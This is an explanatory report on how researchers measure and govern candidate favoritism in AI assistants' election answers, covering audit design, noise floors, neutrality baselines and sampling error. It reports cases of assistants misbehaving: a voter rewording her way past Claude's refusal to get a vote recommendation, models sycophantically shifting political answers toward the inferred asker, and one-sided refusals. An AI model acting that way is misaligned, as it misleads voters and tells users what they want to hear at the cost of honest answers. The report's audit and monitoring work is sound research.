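# Measuring and governing candidate favoritism in AI assistants' political answers

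## What does it mean for an AI assistant to favor a candidate?

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. Voters now use them to look up candidates, and some ask them whom to vote for. Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines have all been accused of favoring one candidate over another, and AI developers now face the same accusation. Researchers investigate it with audits, in which they send a system controlled questions and look for systematic differences in its answers. Many countries already require broadcasters to give rival candidates some degree of balance. If lawmakers imposed a similar duty on AI developers, it would have little effect unless someone could check compliance.

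Candidate favoritism is a systematic difference in how an assistant's answers treat rival candidates or parties, beyond what the chosen standard of neutrality justifies. A single odd answer doesn't count, and neither does a difference that the candidates have earned, as when only one of them has a criminal conviction.

The 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary produced a case that tests this definition. *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a voter named Mia Taylor who photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude supplied voter guides and described each race. In the mayor's race, she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican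 who briefly looked likely to take one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced.

This was a vote recommendation, an answer that names a candidate the user should vote for. It is harder to say whether it was favoritism, because the voter had supplied both the values and the aim, leaving only the tactics to the assistant. When the top two candidates advance, the most effective way to keep a third out is to vote for whoever is competing with him for second place. If Bass was already safely in the top two, Taylor should have voted for Raman. The answer may have been sound advice, bad advice based on stale polls, or the result of a consistent tilt toward incumbents, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which. To find out, a researcher would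 have to ask many times, vary the candidates' standing in the polls, and see whether the assistant helped a conservative with the opposite aim just as willingly.

### How an answer comes about

An answer like the one Taylor received is the product of several stages, and a candidate can gain an advantage at any of them.

An assistant's answer starts with the trained model. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns what words tend to follow what. A senator with twenty years of press coverage appears in that text thousands of times. A first-time challenger may hardly appear, or not at all if the campaign began after the developer stopped collecting text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves in conversation, including when it declines to answer. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler,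 2026) cites evidence that training data significantly affects a model's political responses. It also cites research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints during post-training led models to summarize several positions instead of taking one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude's first refusal came from this kind of training, but Taylor got past it by rewording her request. Before Georgia's Republican primary, ChatGPT resisted when a voter there asked which candidate was the most libertarian, then suggested Brad Raffensperger once he told it to go by voting history.

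The system prompt is hidden text that the developer places before the user's question in every conversation. It could include an instruction not to tell people how to vote, or an instruction to treat one party's claims with more suspicion. Developers can change this text overnight without retraining the model, and Metaxa and Engler note that developers are inconsistent about disclosing the changes. Developers can also use guardrails, which filter incoming questions and outgoing answers. A badly tuned filter could block a question about one candidate but allow the same question about a rival.

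When asked about a current election, an assistant will often search the web and read pages before it answers, a step called retrieval. A candidate's visibility matters a great deal at this step. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material in formats that assistants handle well, such as bullet points.

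NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who raised immigration while weighing the Senate race with ChatGPT. ChatGPT listed the incumbent Shelley Moore Capito's support for stronger border enforcement, for funding the immigration agencies and for the Trump administration's border policies. It had found less detailed material on the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and according to its answer, it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This caution was sensible, but it left Johnson with a full record for one candidate and very little for the other.

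The last stage is memory, the information about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. ChatGPT gained the feature in 2024, and most competitors followed. An assistant that has picked up a user's politics from earlier chats can shift what it emphasizes. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit from Princeton University, found a small shift toward the user's own party. Turning memory off does not make the user anonymous, because the model often still receives a full name, a rough location and some usage data.

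An assistant's answer depends partly on the user's words. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, told the New York Times that assistants tend to mirror the user's biases and to frame candidates' views from the voter's perspective. Models also compose text partly by chance, so the same person asking the same question twice can get two different answers.

### The forms favoritism takes

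Recommending a candidate is the most obvious way to favor one, but there are at least six others. The first example in the table below is the Los Angeles case, and the rest are invented.

| Form | What differs between candidates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote recommendation | Whom the answer tells the user to vote for | Claude's advice to vote for Bass and not Raman |
| Order of naming | Who comes first, over many answers | The incumbent heads the list nine times in ten |
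| Share of mentions | How much space each gets, or whether one appears at all | The answer covers the Republican and the Democrat and omits the Libertarian on the same ballot |
| Tone | How warm or suspicious the wording is | One candidate "has a plan" to lower rents; the other "claims" to have one |
| Choice of sources | Whose pages the answer relies on | Facts about both candidates come from one campaign's website |
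| One-sided errors | Whom the mistakes hurt | Answers repeatedly invent a scandal for one candidate and get the rival's record right |
| One-sided refusals | Whom the assistant will discuss | The assistant lists criticisms of one candidate and declines to do so for the rival |

A voter can see an outright recommendation, but other forms of favoritism mostly become visible only when someone compares many answers, and some, especially tone, require judgment as well as counting. These other forms may also be more common. In the Princeton audit, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit covered only ChatGPT, in five states, over four days, so it does not show that other assistants recommend candidates as rarely. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers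 can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates.

Errors count as favoritism only when they fall unevenly across candidates. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 battleground races. The study found inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, with large differences between services and a gap between English and Spanish. These errors are bad for voters, but a service that gets every candidate's record wrong at the same rate is unreliable but does not favor anyone, so an overall error rate is not enough to establish favoritism.

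Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* relays results from the evaluation company Forum AI, which had experts judge more than 12,500 responses from four widely used chatbots and found a material flaw in about 90% of answers on the midterms. The article's author is one of Forum AI's experts. The figure doesn't separate clear partisan lean from other flaws, such as factual errors and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets, so the share that involves favoritism could be large or small.

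A refusal favors a candidate when it protects them from a question that the assistant will answer about another candidate. Google restricted what its Gemini assistant would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. A restriction like that may frustrate voters, but it isn't favoritism because it applies to every candidate.

Even as chatbots become more accurate, an answer with no errors can still leave out a candidate. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* concludes that chatbots avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still fall short of state and local sources in giving voters the full picture.

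### Opinion and intent

Much of the research on the politics of AI models measures left-right opinion on issues, which is separate from favoring a candidate. A typical study asks a model opinion-poll questions and compares its replies with the public's. Metaxa and Engler describe one from 2023 that found significant gaps between the models' replies and the views of the US population, with larger gaps for some groups, including older and widowed Americans. Such a result reveals something about how a model handles abortion or taxes, but not how it describes two people running for mayor. Bass and Raman are both Democrats, and a model with perfectly centrist opinions could still favor the incumbent because its training data contains more about her. A model whose opinions lean left could also describe a Republican and a Democrat with equal care.

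An assistant's opinions on issues can lead it to favor a candidate when it has to weigh issues on the user's behalf. If a voter asks which candidate has the better housing policy, any lean the model has on rent control becomes a preference between candidates. Issue opinions are therefore a reason to suspect favoritism, but they don't measure it.

Favoritism does not require intent either. OpenAI states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and Anthropic has said that users who ask about politics should get balanced responses that "help them reach their own conclusions". The advice to vote for Bass fits poorly with Anthropic's aim, even though the voter asked for help in choosing. Metaxa and Engler still hold companies responsible, arguing that a model's political output is no accident because developers choose the training data, instructions and interface according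 to their own norms. They also question whether neutrality serves the public when, in their view, misinformation is more pervasive on one side of politics.

Developers do make these choices, but nobody at OpenAI needed to prefer Capito for ChatGPT to have more to say about her than about her challenger. Outsiders also cannot easily judge motives because, as Johns Hopkins University researcher Rafael Batista pointed out to NPR, the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. An audit can show that one candidate regularly comes off better, but it can seldom show whether the developer intended this or whether it resulted from a thin public record or a campaign that had learned to write for AI systems. A definition based on motive would therefore be almost impossible to apply from outside, and a voter who gets a lopsided answer is no better off if it was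 unintended.

### How many people are exposed

The most careful American estimate, which is also the lowest, comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults conducted October 12 to 18, 2026. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, or over 20 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults used chatbots this way. It also reported that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of adults, or between eight and nine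 million people. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

At the other end stands an estimate of 40% of all adults, from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center. (It has nothing to do with the 40% in Pew's breakdown, which is a share of the 8%.) The Algorithms+Elections Project sets the two estimates side by side and puts the difference down to how pollsters ask. Other polls from 2026 bear that out:

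- Pew asked about one tool, chatbots, and one set of elections, weeks before the vote.
- In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do so at least now and then.
- In a March poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 39% said they had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely".

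Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a tariff is could be counted in the broad totals but would not belong in Pew's. Survey results about people's plans also vary. In February, 39% of voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. In May, the polling firm Change Research found only 15% who planned to seek political information from them, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Pew's 8% is the best guide to how many people asked an assistant about the midterms during the campaign. The higher figures are closer to the number who have ever asked one about politics.

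The Princeton post links the 8% to an earlier Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June. The questions and results that Pew Research Center (2026) published with that report include nothing on elections. They do show how many potential users there are: 49% of adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. The figures from outside the United States are older. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information about it.

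None of these chatbot figures covers people who see an AI answer without asking for one. AI search services summarize the pages they find and place the summary above the usual links, so a voter who searches for a candidate's name may read it before reaching the candidate's own site. In Pew's survey for the June report, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they ever had.

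## How do auditors question an assistant so that the results can be trusted?

An auditor who finds an assistant treating one candidate better than another has to rule out other explanations before calling it favoritism. The candidates may have different records. The wording of the question may have helped one of them, or the assistant might have answered differently if asked again. The auditor may also have tested a different version from the one voters use. Auditors deal with most of these problems when they design the test.

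### Elections, questions and pairs

If Republicans lead every race in an audit, auditors can't tell a preference for Republicans from a preference for front-runners. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections, avoided this problem by covering five countries with very different polls. In Austria the far right was polling nearly level with the main center-right party, while in Ireland the radical left and the mainstream right were nearly tied. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, chose ten US states to test whether assistants get voting rules right, so it looked for states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies over how they ran elections. Those criteria are good for finding errors, but they don't balance which party is ahead.

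The questions should resemble what voters ask. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from the University of Pennsylvania, calls for large studies of real use to guide the choice of prompts. The questions should also be balanced. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that many audits of AI models use, and found 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will therefore score as more right-wing than it is. An audit of candidates could be skewed in the same way if it asked mostly about one side's scandals.

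The standard tool for isolating favoritism is the paired prompt, in which the auditor sends the same question twice and changes only the candidate's name or party. Changing only the name or party is hard because the text itself can reveal its author. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tested how a model reads posts on X depending on which Spanish party leader it believes wrote them. The researchers replaced names, parties and campaign hashtags with placeholders, including 54 party slogans picked out by hand. They also asked the model 20 times about each leader and about three control names, two invented and one an opaque code, to check what it already associated with each.

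A paired prompt works best when both versions have the same content, such as the same speech or allegation. If the question is about a candidate's record on housing, swapping the name changes the correct answer, so the two replies should differ. When the assistant can search the web, swapping the name also changes which pages it reads. An auditor can supply the same search results every time, as *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) did for five midterm questions, but then the audit cannot detect any advantage a candidate gains from the assistant's own searches.

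Developers also use paired designs. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions each, with different political slants, and Anthropic asks its model to argue opposing positions. Both methods vary the question but not who is asking it.

### Simulated voters, repetition and dates

A simulated voter is an invented set of political views that the auditor gives to an assistant with a request for voting advice. Unlike real people, two simulated voters can be identical in everything except their politics. The auditor can state the views in one line or reveal them gradually over a conversation. Either way, the assistant has no information about the voter except what the auditor has supplied.

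Because an assistant's answers vary by chance, auditors usually need to ask each question more than once. Metaxa and Engler report from preliminary research that an auditor should repeat a prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Even then, the result for any single question is quite uncertain. If an assistant names the incumbent first in half of its answers, 20 repeats will usually give an estimate between 28% and 72%, and 50 repeats will give one between 36% and 64%. Auditors narrow the range by averaging over many questions.

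The order of names can also bias an audit. If the Democrat's name always comes first in the prompt, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant is responding to party or position, so the order should be random. Each question needs a new chat, because an earlier answer can influence a later one.

Auditors also need to record dates and model versions, because a result applies only to the version they tested. Timoneda recorded the dated version of OpenAI's model and preregistered the rule for choosing systems, meaning the rule was filed in a public plan before data collection. Preregistering the rule prevents an auditor from quietly dropping a system whose results are inconvenient.

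### Three ways to reach an assistant

Auditors can query a model through its API, the interface that software uses. They can also automate accounts in the consumer product, or recruit real users and send questions through their accounts.

| Access route | What the auditor controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| API | Exact text, model version, randomness settings | The consumer product's hidden instructions, filters and memory |
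| Automated accounts | Settings, subscription, timing, empty history | The history that a real user builds up |
| Real users' accounts | The questions and when to send them | Control over each user's history; long lists of questions |

Most audits use the API because it is cheap and easy to repeat. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether its answers match the ones people see in ChatGPT. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and graded how far ChatGPT encouraged or resisted those ideas. OpenAI's documentation presented the two API models they used as equivalents of the ones in the app, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more harmful behavior in the app, though the gap was smaller. A single correction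 factor would therefore not make API results match the app, since the direction of the error depends on the model.

They also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with results another project had collected in August under the same model name. In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, so these gaps are rough estimates.

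Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested the same question on a larger scale. They took questions from nine benchmarks and sent each one to both the API and the consumer product, within seconds of each other, for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All seven scored lower in the product, by 3.4 percentage points on average. On a test of social bias, one GPT model scored better than another through the API but worse in ChatGPT. Adding copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap.

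Neither study included questions about candidates, so their results don't show whether an API audit would make an assistant look more or less partisan than it is. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT cited mostly editorial and review sites in its consumer interface but shifted toward manufacturers' own pages when queried through the API. If the same happened with elections, an API audit of AI search could overstate how much voters' answers depend on campaign websites.

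Automated accounts record answers from the product itself, but they are slow and fragile. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries per three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's rate limit. They also warn that terms of service may restrict this automation, which could put other researchers at legal risk.

Automated accounts also begin with no history, and it is difficult to give them a realistic one. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers built partisan accounts by chatting with ChatGPT until its memory feature stored the intended views. ChatGPT took eight prompts to store a statement about reproductive rights. For the Republican account, it stored nothing after 11 prompts supporting gun rights, and it stored opposition to diversity programs only after 20 prompts and a direct order to remember it. Two accounts meant to differ only in their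 politics may therefore also differ in how much the assistant knows about each user.

Auditors can measure the answers people actually receive by having real users enter the prompts in their own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste in the same prompts. When asked for company recommendations, the assistants included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of the answers users received. Simulated users with written profiles got answers at least as varied as those real users got, so profiles may be a useful substitute, though they can produce too much variation.

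The main limit of this route is people's patience. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used only 13 prompts because pilot participants dropped out of longer surveys. The Algorithms+Elections Project used a browser extension to send its questions automatically, but it still depended on 160 volunteers, who could hide parts of any answer. An API audit can send thousands of matched questions, far more than either approach. The best check on an API audit is probably to repeat a sample of its questions in the consumer product.

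### The noise floor

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Auditors therefore repeat a question under the same conditions to measure how much the answers vary. This variation is called the noise floor. If a Democrat's account and a Republican's account receive different answers, only a difference larger than the noise floor counts as evidence that the account's party affected the answer.

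The method for questioning assistants comes from audits of search engines. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), researchers had a control account and an exact duplicate run the same searches at the same time. Any difference between their results had to be noise, for example from the search company testing a new feature on some users. The researchers also sent all queries from the same part of the network and waited 11 minutes between searches so that one wouldn't affect the next. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) applied the same idea to Amazon, giving each control account a twin.

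For an assistant, the calculation is:

effect of a condition = average difference between answers from different conditions − average difference between repeated answers in the same condition

In an invented example, an auditor rates each answer from −3 (favors the Democrat) to +3 (favors the Republican). Two answers score 1 and 2 with memory on, and two score 0 and −1 with memory off. Pairing each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer gives gaps of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. The two answers within each setting are 1 point apart. Subtracting this from the average gap between settings gives an effect of 1 point.

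The subtraction is necessary because these gaps are distances, which can't be negative, so noise alone produces a positive average. The result shows that memory changed the answers, but not which candidate the change helped. To find that out, the auditor compares the average scores, which are 1.5 with memory on and −0.5 with it off, a shift of 2 points toward the Republican.

Auditors have to measure the noise floor through the same access route as the rest of the audit. Wang and colleagues found that repeated runs of GPT 5.4 Thinking agreed 96.5% of the time through the API but 90.9% of the time in ChatGPT. An auditor who measured the noise floor through the API but ran the comparisons in the app could mistake ordinary randomness for favoritism.

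### What the model infers about the auditor

Even an anonymous auditor's question contains clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much these clues matter by asking the same political questions and changing only how the asker introduced themselves. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses through an API from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, which let them check whether a model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

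Without an introduction from the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. The same line with "progressive Democrat" raised the share only to 85–93%. On the study's main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

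They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They argue that a bare survey question already suggests the asker is an academic who expects a liberal answer, so introducing the asker as a progressive changes little. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time, compared with 87% after the progressive introduction and 19% after the conservative one.

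There are reasons to doubt part of this explanation. A model that leans toward the Democratic option might also name that option when asked what somebody else wants. The models also had more room to move right than left, since they started close to Democrats on most questions. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" answering a survey, the answers moved only slightly to the right, which suggests that much of the default lean would remain even if the models did not take the asker for an academic. There is much stronger evidence that the models give very different answers to a self-described conservative.

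All six models reproduced the left lean that earlier audits found with a single standard prompt, so those audits were not mistaken. But they measured how a model answers a stranger with a questionnaire, and a Republican who has mentioned their politics may get quite different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting both the default result and how much it shifts. Their questions covered issues, not candidates, so the size of the shift for questions about a Senate race is unknown.

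### Separating refusal, position and user

Timoneda's September 2026 audit separately measures whether a system takes a position, what the position is, and whether either depends on the user. A single bias score mixes these together. The audit consists of 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems on five topics, with 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user identity. The scripted user reveals a view over seven messages of small talk, asks a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then presses twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges score the replies from 0 to 10. On abortion, a 10 means the reply says it should be legal in all cases.

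On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers. Its average score ranged from 4.8 for strongly conservative users to 8.4 for strongly liberal ones.
- Google's Gemma declined in all 900 answers.
- Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- Grok declined in 85% of its answers. When it did take a position, its average score ranged from about 0 for strongly conservative users to 4 for strongly liberal ones.

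Every system adapted to the user on a control topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda therefore concludes that restraint on politics is the developer's choice, not a limit of the technology.

Scoring a refusal as 5 out of 10 would make most of these systems look centrist and would hide changes over time. Scored that way, Grok's average fell only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July, but the newer version had stopped adapting to liberal users while continuing to adapt to conservative ones. Earlier audits that discarded refusals, or counted them as neutral, could have missed both patterns. In an audit of candidates, the equivalent would be an assistant that discusses a race with one party's supporters and refuses to discuss it with the other's.

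Timoneda counts a balanced summary that endorses neither side as a refusal, though many voters would consider it the ideal answer. Some findings also rest on few answers. Claude took a position on abortion only 65 times, too few to say reliably how its position shifts with the user. The audit reached the systems through APIs or ran them locally, so its results don't reflect anything the consumer apps add.

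### One-off audits and continuous monitoring

Auditors cannot question last month's version of ChatGPT, so if a developer changes a model in October and reverses the change in December, an audit in January will not detect it. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to ask assistants the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. They also note that filters and memory shape what each user sees.

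Researchers already monitor models repeatedly on a modest scale. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers questioned models repeatedly during the campaign and published the data. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system Metaxa helped build. Every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 topics and records which ones they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more texts related to Israel. In September, GPT-5 started refusing texts on abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. According to Metaxa and Engler, those refusals returned to normal a week later.

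The timing suggests a connection to the news, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI changed a policy. Refusals can also have mundane causes. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. AI Watchman also works through APIs, so it can only approximate what ChatGPT's users see. Each round takes about ten days, so it could easily miss a change that lasted only for the final weekend of a campaign.

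The biggest obstacle is cost. A monitor that asks 100 questions about each of two candidates, 20 times each, across six assistants would collect 24,000 answers per round, or 240,000 over ten weekly rounds, for one race in one language. Through consumer accounts, at the pace Wang and colleagues kept to, collecting one assistant's 4,000 answers per round would take more than three days of nonstop querying. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to pay for shared infrastructure.

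They also expect some companies to sue researchers, as some social media companies have done. They ask legislators for a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who audit or monitor AI systems in the public interest. Without one, a company could use its terms of service to block the most realistic tests of its product.

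## How is an answer scored, and against which standard of neutrality?

An auditor has to score the assistant's answers and then decide what scores a neutral assistant would have received. The second step is harder. The same answers can show a large bias against a party under one standard of neutrality and a much smaller one under another.

### Six measures

The table below defines six measures for an invented race between Smith and Jones.

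| Measure | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation share | answers recommending Smith ÷ answers recommending anyone | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |
| First-mention rate | answers naming Smith first ÷ answers naming any candidate | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Mention share | mentions of Smith ÷ mentions of all candidates | 330 ÷ 600 = 55% |
| Tone difference | average tone toward Smith − average tone toward Jones, each rated from −2 (hostile) to +2 (warm) | 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 |
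| Source slant | (cited pages leaning toward Smith − cited pages leaning toward Jones) ÷ all cited pages | (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Refusal gap | refusal rate on questions about Smith − refusal rate on the same questions about Jones | 4% − 16% = −12 points |

A party's share of recommendations depends heavily on whether the denominator is all answers or only those that recommend someone. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended someone in 2 of 576 answers. If both answers had recommended the same party, that party would have had 100% of the recommendations but been recommended in 0.3% of all answers. An auditor should report both figures.

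Software can easily count first mentions, and such a count already exists for Brazil. But an assistant that always lists candidates alphabetically gives Adams a first-mention rate of 100% against Young, and many people would call that rule neutral. Mention share has a different weakness, because four paragraphs about a candidate's fraud trial raise it as much as four about her achievements.

Tone can be rated in several ways. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, measured support instead of warmth. They collected 4,600 posts on X by politicians from the ruling and opposition sides in 23 countries, asked nine models to react to each one, and compared how often a model supported or opposed each side. They dropped the posts on which a model's stance flipped with the wording of the prompt, which makes the remaining results more reliable but limits them to posts on which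 a model was consistent.

Measuring source slant also requires a rating for every cited page. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label news articles, including by political lean, and an auditor could label an assistant's citations in a similar way. A high-quality source can still be slanted. A candidate's official website is an excellent source for that candidate's positions, but an assistant that cites only that site relies on one side's account of the race.

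Which candidate benefits from a difference in refusal rates between candidates depends on what the questions ask. Refusing fewer questions about Smith helps Smith if the questions ask about achievements, and hurts Smith if they ask for criticism.

### Four standards of neutrality

A measure is evidence of favoritism only if the auditor compares it with a baseline, the distribution of treatment that would count as neutral. Suppose an auditor creates 300 simulated voters, 100 with the views of each of three parties, and asks a chatbot which party each should vote for. The chatbot recommends party A 150 times, B 120 times and C 30 times.

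| Party | Recommendations | Share | Gap from equal treatment (33%) | Poll share | Gap from polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50% | +17 points | 40% | +10 points |
| B | 120 | 40% | +7 points | 35% | +5 points |
| C | 30 | 10% | −23 points | 25% | −15 points |

**Equal treatment** gives every candidate the same share. It's simple and requires no judgment about who is a serious contender, but it becomes awkward on a long ballot, where a candidate with 0.5% support would get as much space as the incumbent.

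**Proportional treatment** gives candidates or parties attention in proportion to their polls or past votes. It fits how many people think about news coverage, but it favors those who are already ahead. If the standard uses past votes, an assistant that never mentioned a party founded since the last election would count as neutral, because that party has none.

**Match to the user** requires the assistant to recommend the party closest to each voter's stated views. In the example, the target is the same as under equal treatment, 100 recommendations per party, only because the auditor created groups of equal size. If the 300 voters had mirrored the polls, the target for party C would have been 75.

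To check this standard, the auditor has to compare each voter's views with the advice that voter received, because a chatbot could recommend each party exactly 100 times and still recommend the wrong party to every voter. In the example, C received only 30 recommendations, so at least 70 of its 100 supporters were steered to another party or had no match, and the chatbot matched at most 230 of the 300 voters, or 77%. The auditor also needs a rule for which party is closest to a voter's views. Voting advice applications supply one, which is why the Dutch data protection regulator compared chatbots' advice with theirs.

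**Factual accuracy** has no target share. The auditor checks each statement against the record and asks whether errors and omissions fall more heavily on one side. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) did this for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They used as their reference the positions that parties had supplied to two voting advice applications, Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. They asked three models for a party's position, first giving them the party's statement, then removing it, making it vague, or adding a contradictory one.

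Their results show how accuracy and equal tone can conflict. In Germany the models scored about 98% on impartiality, but they repeatedly softened a party's language. Peters and colleagues count this as a failure because it makes the party seem milder to voters than it is. An auditor who measured only differences in tone would reach the opposite conclusion, since softening the harshest party's words makes the answers about all parties sound more alike.

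Accuracy can conflict with the other standards too. If one of two candidates has been convicted of corruption, accurate answers will be less favorable to that candidate, and equal tone would require the assistant to play down the conviction. Under the matching standard, the assistant should name candidate C to a voter who agrees with C on every issue, even if C is polling badly.

No single baseline suits every measure. Equal treatment makes most sense for the order of names, which is easy to randomize. Proportional treatment is defensible for how much space candidates get in a general overview, although it disadvantages newcomers. For a vote recommendation, the user's own views are the only sensible basis, since proportional treatment would mean recommending a candidate who polls at 25% to a quarter of that candidate's opponents. Tone should follow the facts about each candidate. An auditor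 who states the baseline before collecting data avoids the temptation to pick the one that produces the most striking gap.

Neutrality also depends on what the user asked for. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that neutrality has no single numerical definition and is a property of the question and answer together. A speech praising Smith is a lopsided answer to "Who is running?" but a good one if the user asked for a speech supporting Smith.

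### Sampling error

Chance can produce a gap from any baseline. The usual 95% margin for a share p, measured in n answers, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an assistant names one of two candidates first in 60 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which barely excludes an even split. If it names the candidate first in 30 of 50 answers, also 60%, the interval runs from 46% to 74%, so the true rate could well be an even split. An auditor needs about 380 answers to tell a true rate of 55% from an even split.

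In the three-party example, C's 10% share has an interval of about 7% to 13%, so sampling error is too small to explain either the 23-point gap or the 15-point gap. The auditor's choice of baseline changes the gap by 8 points, well above the sampling error of about 3 points.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the auditor had written only ten voter profiles and used each one 30 times, the 300 answers would contain much less information than answers to 300 different profiles. An auditor who tests 20 races should also expect about one to look biased by chance, even if the assistant is perfectly neutral.

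### Judges and how to check them

Software can count names, but a reader has to judge tone and subtle steering. Human readers bring their own politics, so a finding is more convincing when people on both sides agree. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discussed contentious topics. Such agreement is still a measure of perception, and readers can share a mistaken idea of what a balanced answer looks like.

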